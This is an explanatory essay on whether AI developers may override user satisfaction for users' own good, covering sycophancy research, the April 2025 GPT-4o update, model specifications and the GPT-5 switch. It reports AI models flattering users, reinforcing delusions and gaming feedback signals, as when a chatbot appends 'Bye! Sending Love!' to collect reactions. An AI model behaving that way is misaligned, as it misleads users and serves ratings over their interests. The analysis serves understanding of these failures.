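# Whether AI Developers May Override User Satisfaction in the Name of User Interest

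## What it means to override user satisfaction

Companies that build AI chatbots such as ChatGPT decide how warm, agreeable and blunt the chatbots' answers are. They mostly follow their users' tastes, since they train their models partly on ratings of past answers. Occasionally a company releases behaviour that its users like less, on the grounds that it is better for them. In the best-known case, OpenAI angered many users in August 2025 by replacing ChatGPT's popular model GPT-4o with GPT-5, a less validating successor.

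Suppose a woman pastes her plan for a café into a chatbot. She means to spend $60,000 of savings, assumes 200 customers a day from the first week, and has left wages out of the budget. She sees two possible answers and prefers the first. In that one, she reads that the plan is thoughtful and her passion comes through, along with an offer to design the logo. In the second, she reads that nothing supports the customer figure, that the café loses money once she pays staff, and that a weekend market stall would test the idea before she signs a lease.

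Her preference is an example of user satisfaction, which is what users like at the time. Developers infer it from ratings, choices, return visits and complaints. Her interest is what is good for her, and here it probably lies with the answer she liked less, since her own savings are at risk. Engagement is a third concept, meaning how much and how often people use a product. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report from Meta on training its social chatbots, splits it into breadth (the share of periods in a test week in which a user was active, averaged over users) and depth (the average amount of use among people who used the product at all). The café owner could come back every evening for more encouragement, which would raise both numbers while her savings ran down.

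The flattering answer is an example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate users beyond what the facts or merits support. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sycophancy from error, because a sycophantic answer may contain no false statement, and from empathy, which involves understanding the other person. It classifies sycophancy according to whether the model validates a factual claim (200 customers a day), an evaluation (this is a good plan) or a feeling (her excitement). *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) tested four models and found that their unearned praise was mostly for the user's work or conclusions, and less often for the user personally. Such praise was also far more frequent on questions with no answer key. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced it in 41.9% of responses on moral reasoning and 1.3% on economics questions. Models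 therefore flatter most where a developer will find it hardest to prove that the frank answer was right.

Suppose the developer retrains the model, for the sake of users like her, to give the frank answer unless asked for something else. This is an override, a deliberate choice of behaviour that users like less, made for their own good. A bug that makes a model colder is not an override, nor is a cheaper model that users dislike, nor a setting that users switch on themselves. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers offer an opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being, and a café owner who chose it would be getting the frankness she asked for.

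### How ratings become a training signal

After its first training on large amounts of text, a language model has no consistent way of responding. Developers give it one in later stages of training, which usually include reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) describes the usual procedure. People, often paid crowdworkers, compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. A second model, called a reward model or preference model, learns from these choices to score any answer. The developer then trains the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely.

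*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how flattery enters this procedure through the scores, although it is not an explicit part of the procedure. In the standard model of pairwise choice, the difference between two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Training then multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr) and rescales the results to sum to one. Here r is the answer's score and β measures how hard the developer optimises.

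The café case shows how this can amplify a mild preference. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the flattering answer, so the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the untrained model gives the two answers equally often. With β at 1, the trained model flatters 60% of the time. With β at 5 and the same rater preferences, the odds become 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6 to 1, and the model flatters 88% of the time.

The effect is limited if the original model almost never flatters, because there is little to amplify. It also depends on how strongly raters prefer one answer to another, so a few corrections that they favour overwhelmingly can outweigh many cases where they slightly prefer flattery. Shapira and colleagues therefore measured how often reward models favour flattery in practice. They took factual questions in which the user states or presses a mistaken view, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers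 to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. As the pool of answers grew, choosing the top-scoring one made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

Raters favour agreement partly as a matter of taste and partly because they cannot always tell which answer is true. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from a dataset collected by the developer Anthropic and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer won. Truthfulness also helped, and no single feature moved the probability by more than about six percentage points. The same researchers showed crowdworkers a persuasive endorsement of a misconception beside a correction with reasons. The workers, who had no internet access and were rating answers to somebody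 else's message, tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. On the hardest ones, the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the endorsement above the explained correction 45% of the time, though this was a severe test because each endorsement was the best of 4,096 drafts.

Preference data favor agreement less consistently than the usual summary suggests, which is that people like flattery and so training produces flatterers. In October 2026, researchers at Meta re-examined three preference datasets, asking for each comparison whether the user's claim deserved agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the preferred answer was more agreeable than its rival only somewhat more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in the three sets. The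 gap was often largest where agreement was warranted. On false claims about moral and personal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers, and slightly negative in Community Alignment, a set gathered across five countries to study diverse values. The signal therefore depends on who votes and what they think they are voting for. Because votes don't record reasons, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), writing on OpenAI's alignment blog, paired contested prompts with explicit statements of the values behind people's choices. The reward model receives the same data point whether the café owner picked the first answer for its praise or for the logo.

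Ratings from users of a live product are distorted in further ways. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta chatbot trained partly on "Love" reactions, the heart emoji that users attach to about one message in a thousand. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version that gave this signal the most weight drew 28% more Love reactions than the version that gave it none. But its tone turned bubbly, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Safety fell partly because users seldom send hearts in response to a refusal, even a proper one. When this training was pushed too far, the model ended its messages with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to collect reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* reports a related problem with the thumbs-up button. Users tend to press it at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries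 cluster, and not when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, so training on it teaches a model to be pleasant and to stop asking such questions. The developers decided not to train directly on that signal and used it only to help rank candidate answers.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that trained it partly on user satisfaction, using a new reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also included better use of memory and fresher data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI concluded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Training combines the reward signals, so adding a new one can dilute an old one even if no one intends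 it.

The update did well in the usual automated evaluations and A/B test, in which the company gave the new version to a small number of users and compared results. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that users preferred this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. But members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had talked with HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and too lavish in validating the user.

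Accounts differ on how clear that warning was. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off but that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI's release checks included no test for it, and the company launched the model on the basis of users' response. The good A/B result is unsurprising in hindsight, because the test measured user approval, which the new training signal had rewarded.

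The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once. One mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday 28 April it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included the restored version, which OpenAI kept for its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

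*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, attributed the model's sycophancy to giving too much weight to short-term feedback, and added that a single default could not suit 500 million weekly users. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI said that it had no deployment test for sycophancy, that its A/B tests lacked the right signals, and that it should have listened more closely to its testers. It also said it had been slow to see how many people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. It promised that behaviour problems could from then on block a launch even when the A/B results looked good.

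That promise matters more here than the rollback. The rollback only partly overrode user satisfaction, since the loudest users were demanding it, even if users in the A/B test had liked the model. The promise is a standing policy of overriding user satisfaction, because it is a commitment to hold back a model that test users prefer if staff judge it bad for them.

### Whose judgment takes over

Once a developer stops treating approval as the measure of good behaviour, it needs another measure, which somebody has to choose. OpenAI acknowledged this when it wrote that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". Such interpretation is a power, because whoever decides that the café owner's click does not show what she needs replaces her judgment with their own.

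A developer could keep the user as judge but ask her later. OpenAI first responded to the April episode by giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, and Anderson and colleagues propose tracking delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards the user's goals. This helps, because a café owner who looks back after a year knows things she did not know when she clicked. But someone still chooses which outcomes to measure and when, and a longer horizon alone guarantees little. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said that it did not measure success by time spent, but that it did watch whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that the product is useful, and daily return is one of the measures on which HH had won.

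A developer that substitutes its own judgment for users' must justify that judgment, and evidence that users like flattery is not enough. The developer faces a charge of paternalism because it has decided what is good for adults who never asked it to and has put its choice in place of theirs. The charge is more serious because the company may be wrong about people it has never met and has a financial stake in how they behave.

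Anyone making or judging such a decision can take the questions in this order, because an early answer sometimes makes the later ones unnecessary.

1. What had the developer promised about how its models would behave, in particular in its model specification, the published statement of how they should?
2. What did it actually do to users, with what notice, and could they go back?
3. Was that paternalism, or something else, such as correcting a defect?
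4. What is the interest of these users, and by what standard?
5. Does the evidence show that their satisfaction departs from that interest in this kind of conversation?
6. If it does, who is entitled to decide for them?
7. Were the means acceptable, and did anyone check whether users ended up better off?

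## What developers have promised in their model specifications

Developers have made most of their promises about flattery in their model specifications. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution, and Microsoft has published a draft code of conduct. These documents are long and full of uncontroversial virtues, so it helps to ask whose view of the user's good the developer relies on, what the model does if the user disagrees, and whether the user can switch the behaviour off.

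In the café owner's case, a model might question her customer figure because she has said she cannot afford to lose her savings, or because its developer thinks people ought to face facts. If she hears the objection and still asks for the logo, the model might draw it or keep arguing. She may or may not have a way to tell the model that she wants no objections at all. The developer overrides her very little if its model works from her own goals, gives way after one warning and lets her turn the warnings off, but it takes the decision away from her if its model does the opposite in all three respects.

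### How OpenAI ranks its instructions

OpenAI has published versions of the Model Spec since 2024. In February 2025, it put the text in the public domain and announced in *sharing the latest model spec* that it would no longer write a blog post about every update, so anyone relying on the document has to check for changes. The newest version came out on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that OpenAI rewrote the document because models now take more consequential actions and need to judge situations that their instructions do not cover.

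*OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) lists the values in OpenAI's rewritten model specification as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The rewrite also drops most of the rules on style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, judged the new and previous versions similar in philosophy and in practice, and found the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. The October 2025 version, which sets out that ranking at length (OpenAI, 2025), therefore remains a good guide to how it works.

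Every instruction a model receives has a level of authority, and so does every rule in the Spec itself:

- Root rules are fixed. Users cannot change them, and neither can OpenAI through a message to the model. Most are prohibitions, for example on helping to cause a catastrophe.
- System rules come from OpenAI, which can vary them by product or by the user's age.
- Developer instructions come from companies that build their own applications on OpenAI's models.
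- User instructions are what the person types. The Spec also contains rules at this level, which hold until somebody explicitly asks for something else.
- Guidelines are the weakest rules. They give way to mere context, so a user who asks for a realistic pirate has implicitly lifted the guideline against swearing.

When two instructions conflict, the model follows the one with more authority, or the later one if both are at the same level. OpenAI writes that it prefers to place as many rules as possible at the guideline level, to give users the most control and avoid being paternalistic. So when OpenAI puts a rule at a higher level, it has decided that hints about what a user would like should not be enough to change the model's behaviour.

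OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes the Spec as a target, usually set up to three months ahead of what current models do. If training teaches a model to behave otherwise, OpenAI says it treats that as a serious bug. It adds that the Spec describes the model, not the entire product. A user can therefore cite the Spec when complaining that ChatGPT flatters, but it is much less useful for complaining that OpenAI has withdrawn a favourite model. One of OpenAI's commitments for ChatGPT does bear on such changes. OpenAI promises to be transparent about the important rules behind its models' behaviour and the reasons for them, and to provide further transparency when it adapts that behaviour in significant ways.

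### The rule against sycophancy

The October 2025 text contains a user-level rule headed "Don't be sycophantic". The substance of a factual answer should not depend on how the user phrases the question or which side the user has taken. The model may sympathise with the reasons for a mistaken view, but it should not change its position just to agree. On matters of judgment, such as a critique of someone's work, it should give constructive feedback and act as a firm sounding board rather than hand out praise.

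OpenAI illustrates the rule with a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. The good answer praises the poem's specificity, suggests adding a sensory detail, and mentions that the syllable count departs from the traditional pattern. The bad answer is just as friendly but doesn't mention the syllable count. In another example, a user suspects that a good definition of the electoral college is "kind of bad". OpenAI marks a model down for gushing over the definition or for agreeing with the user's vague complaint without saying anything useful.

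The model can still be warm. When a user announces that they got into law school, OpenAI wants the model to celebrate, and it counts asking whether the user feels ready for the workload as a violation. This differs from the café case because the student is sharing an achievement, not submitting a flawed plan. However, the model may not tell white lies. If someone who cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive him, the model may not assure him that she will, even to calm him down.

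The newest version keeps the core of this. According to Constantin, the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) adds that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but that the model should not assume they want one from what it thinks they would like. In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, users who have told ChatGPT that they are committed Democrats should still get both sides' arguments about a Supreme Court decision, unless they have asked for a partisan account.

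On style, however, OpenAI has moved toward deferring to users. It removed most of its detailed style guidance because, as Infobae reports, it now wants the style of an answer to follow each user's preferences, inferred from their feedback and context. A model may therefore infer from these signals that someone likes warmth, but not that they would like to hear good news. This distinction is sensible but hard to teach, because a thumbs-up on a warm, flattering answer is evidence of both preferences.

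OpenAI's Model Spec already had a rule against sycophancy when the company released the flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, so the rollback returned the model to a published standard. A developer has a better case for removing a behaviour that users like when it is enforcing a rule it has already published than when it discovers only afterwards that the behaviour was bad for them.

### Conflicts with a user's long-term goals

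Since February 2025, OpenAI's guidance has been that a model with doubts about the whole direction of a conversation should note its concern briefly and then respect the user's decision. The October 2025 text places this at the guideline level, under the heading "Highlight possible misalignments", where a misalignment is a mismatch between what the user is asking for now and what they want in the long run.

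In the main example, a fed-up user plans to quit their job tomorrow and asks for help with a resignation letter. In earlier conversations, the user had said that saving for a home and having a stable income were top priorities. OpenAI wants the model to pause before drafting, point out how quitting would affect the down payment, and suggest some alternatives. It considers simply writing the letter a violation. In a milder example, a user insists that the Earth is flat. The model answers that scientists disagree and that it is not there to persuade anyone, and does not argue further.

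In the resignation case, the model's idea of what is good for the user comes from the user. When the user gives no such evidence, OpenAI wants the model to assume by default that people's long-term goals include learning, self-improvement and truth-seeking. Elsewhere, OpenAI has it assume a weak preference for kindness and "the general flourishing of humanity". Few people would reject these goals, but they still reflect a view of what is good for people, and that view favours frank answers. A user who wants twenty minutes of encouragement after a bad day, and has no wish to improve at anything, does not fit the assumption very well.

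The October 2026 version keeps this approach and explains it more fully. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI criticises models that optimise for "immediate approval" and models that privately decide what someone "really" wants, which it says risks "paternalism or worse". The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. It can then raise these points, for instance before the user sends an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. Mowshowitz summarises the position as warning people when they are being foolish and then letting them go ahead.

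Clubic describes one of the new examples. A user has asked ChatGPT to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse, and later asks for a chocolate fondant. The model should ask one question and place the order if the user confirms the exception. If the same user orders cupcakes for a child's class, the model should not ask.

The example is clear but easy, because this user requested the interference in advance. Mowshowitz's complaint that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, and so teach little about difficult cases, applies here. The café owner never asked anyone to protect her from enthusiasm, so the model has to work out on its own whether she has a long-term goal at stake and whether it is worth mentioning.

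### The commitment on revenue and time

OpenAI's October 2025 model specification also forbids the model to pursue revenue for OpenAI or push paid plans on users, under a root-level rule headed "No other objectives". If a free-plan user is curious about upgrading but short of money, and only needs coding hints and help with emails, the model should say that the free plan may well be enough.

That wording does not mention time spent in the product, although its list of forbidden goals is open-ended. In March 2026, OpenAI described the same section as a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site".

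A rule about the goals a model may pursue in conversation does not govern how the company chooses between models. The flattering GPT-4o of April 2025 did not need to have daily visits as a goal, because OpenAI chose that version based on users' positive response. The March wording covers more of that process, since it is about what OpenAI itself intends to optimise. It is also harder for an outsider to check, because there is less evidence of a company's intentions than of a model's answers.

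The other difficulty is the word "non-beneficial", because the commitment leaves OpenAI to decide on which evenings the café owner gets useful help and on which she comes back for praise. The commitment would rule out a feature whose only purpose was to keep people typing, but it gives little guidance about a warm, attentive model that people enjoy for hours, which is the sort of product usually in dispute.

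### When a user asks for praise only

Suppose the café owner writes, "Tell me only what is good about my plan." Under the October 2025 text, the model would work through the request roughly as follows.

The user's message and the rule against sycophancy both have user-level authority, but the rule is a default, so her explicit request overrides it. The model should therefore do as she asks. Lecturing her on the value of criticism instead would breach the Spec, under which the model should never refuse a request unless a higher rule requires it.

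The rule against lying is a separate default, and she has not asked the model to drop it. She wants a selection of true things. The model can praise the menu and the choice of street, if they deserve it, but it should not call 200 customers a day realistic. The text can support either mentioning the missing wages or leaving them out. OpenAI counts it as a lie of omission to deliberately withhold information that would materially change the user's understanding, and the wages would certainly change hers, but she asked the model to leave out bad news.

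The guidance on raising concerns probably settles the matter in practice. It is only a guideline, so an explicit request overrides it. But a root-level section on following the spirit of instructions compares the model to a conscientious employee, who may politely push back when a request runs against the user's best interests and then respects the final decision. The model would most naturally write one sentence noting that the budget leaves out wages and offering to go through it later, then give the praise. If she replies that she knows, the model should drop the subject.

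If she only hints at what she wants, by writing that she has dreamed of this for ten years and is terribly nervous, the model may soften its tone but should not change its verdict, because a hint is not enough to override a user-level rule. OpenAI has also promised that customisation and personalisation in ChatGPT will not override anything above the guideline level. A friendlier tone setting should therefore change only how the model phrases its criticism.

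She might instead be using another company's app, built on an OpenAI model, whose developer has told the model to praise every business plan. Developers' instructions outrank users', so this one overrides the rule against sycophancy even if she asks for frankness. OpenAI acknowledges, in an example about political opinions, that the user may not know a developer has changed the default. It gives developers this latitude partly because it expects those who impose overly restrictive rules on their users to lose out in the market. That is reasonable to hope about restrictions, but not about flattery, which may well attract users.

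### Whether the rule fits OpenAI's own reasons

In its March 2026 explanation, OpenAI makes a general argument against letting models act on a theory of the good. It writes that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one that models should pursue on their own initiative. It argues that training models to choose which instructions to follow based on the company's idea of the social good would leave OpenAI "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It prefers a chain of command that people can predict, even where some of them dislike the result.

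A rule that limits flattery for the user's sake can be defended without any theory of the good life, even though it looks like a small part of the adjudication that OpenAI wants to avoid. The rule does not let the model disobey anyone, since a user who wants praise can ask for it. OpenAI requires an explicit request on the grounds that truthfulness and objectivity are "anchors for trust and predictability" and should not drift with a model's impression of the user. Users who ask for a one-sided answer know that it is one-sided, so they are better placed to judge it than users whose chatbot has learned to agree with them without their knowledge.

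The reply is strongest for facts, such as whether the café loses money after wages, and gets weaker as the conversation moves away from them. Deciding whether praise goes too far for a poem, or for someone's choice to leave a partner, requires a standard, and the model's standard comes from OpenAI's training. The default also matters a great deal. OpenAI can fairly say that anybody may switch the rule off, but a user has to know that the rule exists and think of writing the instruction. Some people would also be embarrassed to ask for compliments that they would have enjoyed getting unasked.

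OpenAI's argument about society is therefore consistent with the rule but does not justify it. The justification has to be that users benefit from knowing what kind of answer they are getting. It would be more honest for OpenAI to admit that the Spec contains a modest view of what is good for users, in which truth and self-improvement rank fairly high, and to defend that view directly.

### Claude's constitution

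Anthropic published Claude's constitution in its current style in January 2026. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's principles as rules of action and Anthropic's as an attempt to form character and virtue. Anthropic writes largely to the model, explains its reasons at length, and mostly wants Claude to use judgment where OpenAI would assign a level of authority.

Anthropic's constitution treats concern for wellbeing as part of helpfulness. Claude should attend to what the person immediately wants but also give weight to their long-term flourishing. It should not be sycophantic or encourage engagement or reliance that is against the person's genuine interest. Anthropic notes that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests to their long-term detriment, and wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people go back to because the friendship is good for them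 and not out of compulsion.

Anthropic's specification for Claude accepts reliance that the person would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, and relying on Claude is then fine, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other people to turn to.

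Reflective endorsement is a demanding standard for a chatbot because nobody can observe it during the conversation. Claude has to estimate what the user would approve of after informed, unhurried thought, often from a few paragraphs of text. OpenAI's newest Spec involves a similar estimate, but mainly as a reason for saying something to the user. Under Anthropic's approach, the estimate can also change how Claude behaves without any discussion, such as how much it encourages someone to keep coming back, so the user has less opportunity to say that the estimate is wrong.

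Anthropic tells Claude to avoid paternalism and moralising, which it calls disrespectful, and to draw on humanity's accumulated wisdom about being a good presence in someone's life. Anthropic takes that wisdom to be that flattery, encouraging isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns are corrosive, while honesty and support for a person's growth show care. If a legal activity endangers only the person who wants to do it, Claude should generally favour their autonomy. This guidance gives Claude a firmer basis for its decisions than its own taste, but it doesn't settle cases where the accumulated wisdom conflicts. For example, cultures disagree a good deal about when a friend should be blunt.

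Users can change some of Claude's behaviour, for example by asking for harsh feedback, or by asking it to stop suggesting professional help when they discuss personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk. But Anthropic holds Claude to a standard of honesty that excludes even white lies. It regards a user's instructions as context that changes what the best answer is, but not the norms for judging it. Claude could list the strengths of the café owner's plan if she asked, but she could not get it to say sincerely that a bad plan was good.

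The two documents compare as follows.

| | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Whose view of the user's good | The user's known goals, plus an assumption that people want to learn, improve and find the truth | What the person would endorse on reflection, informed by common human wisdom about care |
| If the user disagrees | Raise the concern briefly, then respect the decision | Voice the concern, and generally lean towards autonomy where only the user is at risk |
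| Can the user switch it off? | Yes, by asking explicitly; hints are not enough | Partly: the user can change tone and emphasis, but not the standard of honesty |
| Engagement | No optimising for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site" | Engaging only as a trusted friend is |
| Main weakness | Most users never change a default | The user may not see the judgment being made |

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, is mainly about keeping AI under human control, rather than about conflicts between what users want and what is good for them. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Under that ranking, the model yields when people overrule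 it, but the ranking doesn't settle how frank the model should be with a café owner who wants encouragement. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revision to guide development from 2027, so for now it is more a statement of direction than a promise to users.

### How well the models comply

OpenAI has tested its models against its own Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a set of 596 short conversations covering 225 specific requirements, drawn from every section of the Spec that deals with text. Researchers wrote the prompts with help from models and checked each by hand. The model under test responds to each prompt, and GPT-5 Thinking grades each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, using the Spec and a short marking guide. A response passes if its median score is 6 or 7.

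| Model | Responses that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

GPT-4o, the model that many users wanted restored in August 2025, followed the Spec least. This gives OpenAI some support, since the replacement was an improvement by its own published standard, but the support is limited because Guo and Wolfe report no separate figure for sycophancy in their discussion of the results. The widest gap they mention was almost 30 percentage points, between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking, in the section on doing good work, which covers things like accuracy. A user could accept these results and still prefer talking to GPT-4o.

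The scores have other limits. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute numbers too seriously, because the scores do not weight prompts by importance or by how often such situations arise. The prompts are simple and everyday, and each requirement has only two or three. OpenAI judged older models against rules it partly wrote after training them. The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, was also the top-scoring model. In a test of this size, chance could easily explain the two-point gap between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking, but not the 17-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking.

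Anthropic has studied real conversations, which are closer to what users experience. Its May 2026 study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, found that Claude was sycophantic in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, the two subjects that stood out. These figures can't be compared with OpenAI's, because Anthropic measured one fault in one kind of conversation. But they show that Claude fell well short of its constitution on subjects where nobody can look up the right answer and where users may be most inclined to act on what it says.

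Reducing flattery can also work against other promises in the same specification. On 29 October 2026, the day it published the new Spec, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind free ChatGPT and the cheaper Go plan, to give shorter answers and flatter less. Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI's safety documents, that the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the model offered in August. Answers to health questions became about 12% shorter. After adjustment for length, the model's score on HealthBench, OpenAI's test of such answers, fell from 50.4 to 48.2 out of 100, and from 27.2 to 22.8 on the harder questions. Its score on a test of mental-health conversations fell from 51.7 to 48.7, with a standard error of about one point for the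 new version.

The October 2025 Spec makes avoiding factual errors and avoiding sycophancy both user-level rules, so their ranking gives no reason to trade one for the other. These figures also don't prove that less flattery caused the errors, because OpenAI shortened the answers in the same update. To judge the trade, a user would need to know how much the flattery fell. OpenAI's announcement included no comparative results on that and no sample conversations, according to Infobae, which cites the technology site Mixed. People on the Plus and Pro plans kept their usual model and would get the new one only after using up their message allowance.

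## What happened when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave but leaves the company free to decide which of them people can use. OpenAI used that freedom on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It restored GPT-4o to paying users within days, began diverting some of their conversations to other models in September, and retired it permanently in February 2026. The September diversions are well described as a company taking a flattering chatbot away from people for their own good. The February retirement may also fit that description, but the August removal hardly does.

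### The removal and the reversal

Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it, longer than any model since the original ChatGPT. GPT-5 also replaced o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes the new product as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them for each query. Paying users could still select the reasoning model, but GPT-4o was no longer an option for any user.

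OpenAI gave no notice before removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) noted that an account lost the older models as soon as it received GPT-5, and that ChatGPT would switch old conversations to the closest GPT-5 equivalent. GPT-4o remained available only through the API, which other companies' software uses to access OpenAI's models.

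OpenAI presented the change in tone as an improvement. It called GPT-5 "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o and said it used fewer unnecessary emojis. On prompts designed to draw out sycophancy, the share of sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. OpenAI acknowledged that such reductions can lower user satisfaction, but said this one had come with other measurable gains. For people who wanted a different tone, it also introduced four optional personalities, called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. All four had met its internal standard on sycophancy, but none reproduced the tone of GPT-4o.

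Users almost immediately filled Reddit's ChatGPT forum with complaints about losing a tool or a companion. Daring Fireball's *OpenAI Brings Back Legacy ChatGPT 4o Model in Response to Outcry* (2025) quotes a subscriber who had used GPT-4o for ideas, o3 for logic and GPT-4.5 for writing, and who cancelled after losing a workflow of eight models overnight. Another user described GPT-4.5 as "my only friend" and was hurt when its replacement answered with a single businesslike sentence. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* (2025) cites a post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression.

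The next day, 8 August, Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that OpenAI would bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers and would watch usage to decide how long to support it. On 12 August he announced that it was back in the menu for all paying users, and promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. Free users did not get it back.

### Altman's post on attachment

During the same few days, Altman published a long post on X about what the company had learned. Kellogg (2025) transcribed it in *instead of AGI we got.. gpt-4o withdrawal*. Altman described the post as current thinking and "not yet an official OpenAI position", though it is often quoted as OpenAI's policy.

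Altman wrote that people's attachment to particular models seemed different from and stronger than their attachment to earlier technology, and that OpenAI had been tracking this for about a year. He admitted that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on in their workflows had been a mistake. This admission applies more to the subscriber who used eight models than to the one who had lost a friend, and Altman was more ambivalent about such friendships.

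Altman did not want the model to reinforce delusions in fragile users who were prone to them, and he considered that case clear. He found it harder to judge cases where people feel better after each conversation while the chatbot nudges them away from their longer-term well-being "(however they define it)", or where they want to use ChatGPT less but feel unable to. He did not mind heavy reliance if users were getting good advice, making progress towards their own goals and growing more satisfied with their lives over the years. He said OpenAI would generally treat adults like adults, which would sometimes include "pushing back on users to ensure they are getting what they really want".

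These phrases imply different standards. Under "however they define it", the user decides what well-being means, while "what they really want" allows somebody else to decide. OpenAI has since moved towards the user's own definition, at least in its written policy, the October 2026 Model Spec.

Altman also does not say in the post that OpenAI removed GPT-4o because of these worries. He was describing a problem that the backlash had made visible. A message in Kellogg's thread from an OpenAI employee who posts as roon fits this reading. Roon found some people's interactions with GPT-4o frightening, and had not realized the scale of this before the attempted removal.

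### How far the August removal was an override

OpenAI made two decisions on 7 August that people often conflate. It replaced the default model with a less flattering one, and it removed the option to use the old one.

OpenAI partly overrode user satisfaction when it made GPT-5 less flattering by default. It knew that cutting sycophancy can reduce satisfaction, did so anyway, and connected the decision with its goal of helping people use ChatGPT well. Three days before the launch, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, it had admitted that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. But OpenAI does not seem to have expected users to like GPT-5 less overall. According to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* (2025), Altman told reporters the week after the launch that the company had assumed just about everyone would be happy with an upgraded model. That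 assumption was a forecast about user satisfaction, and it was wrong for a vocal group of users.

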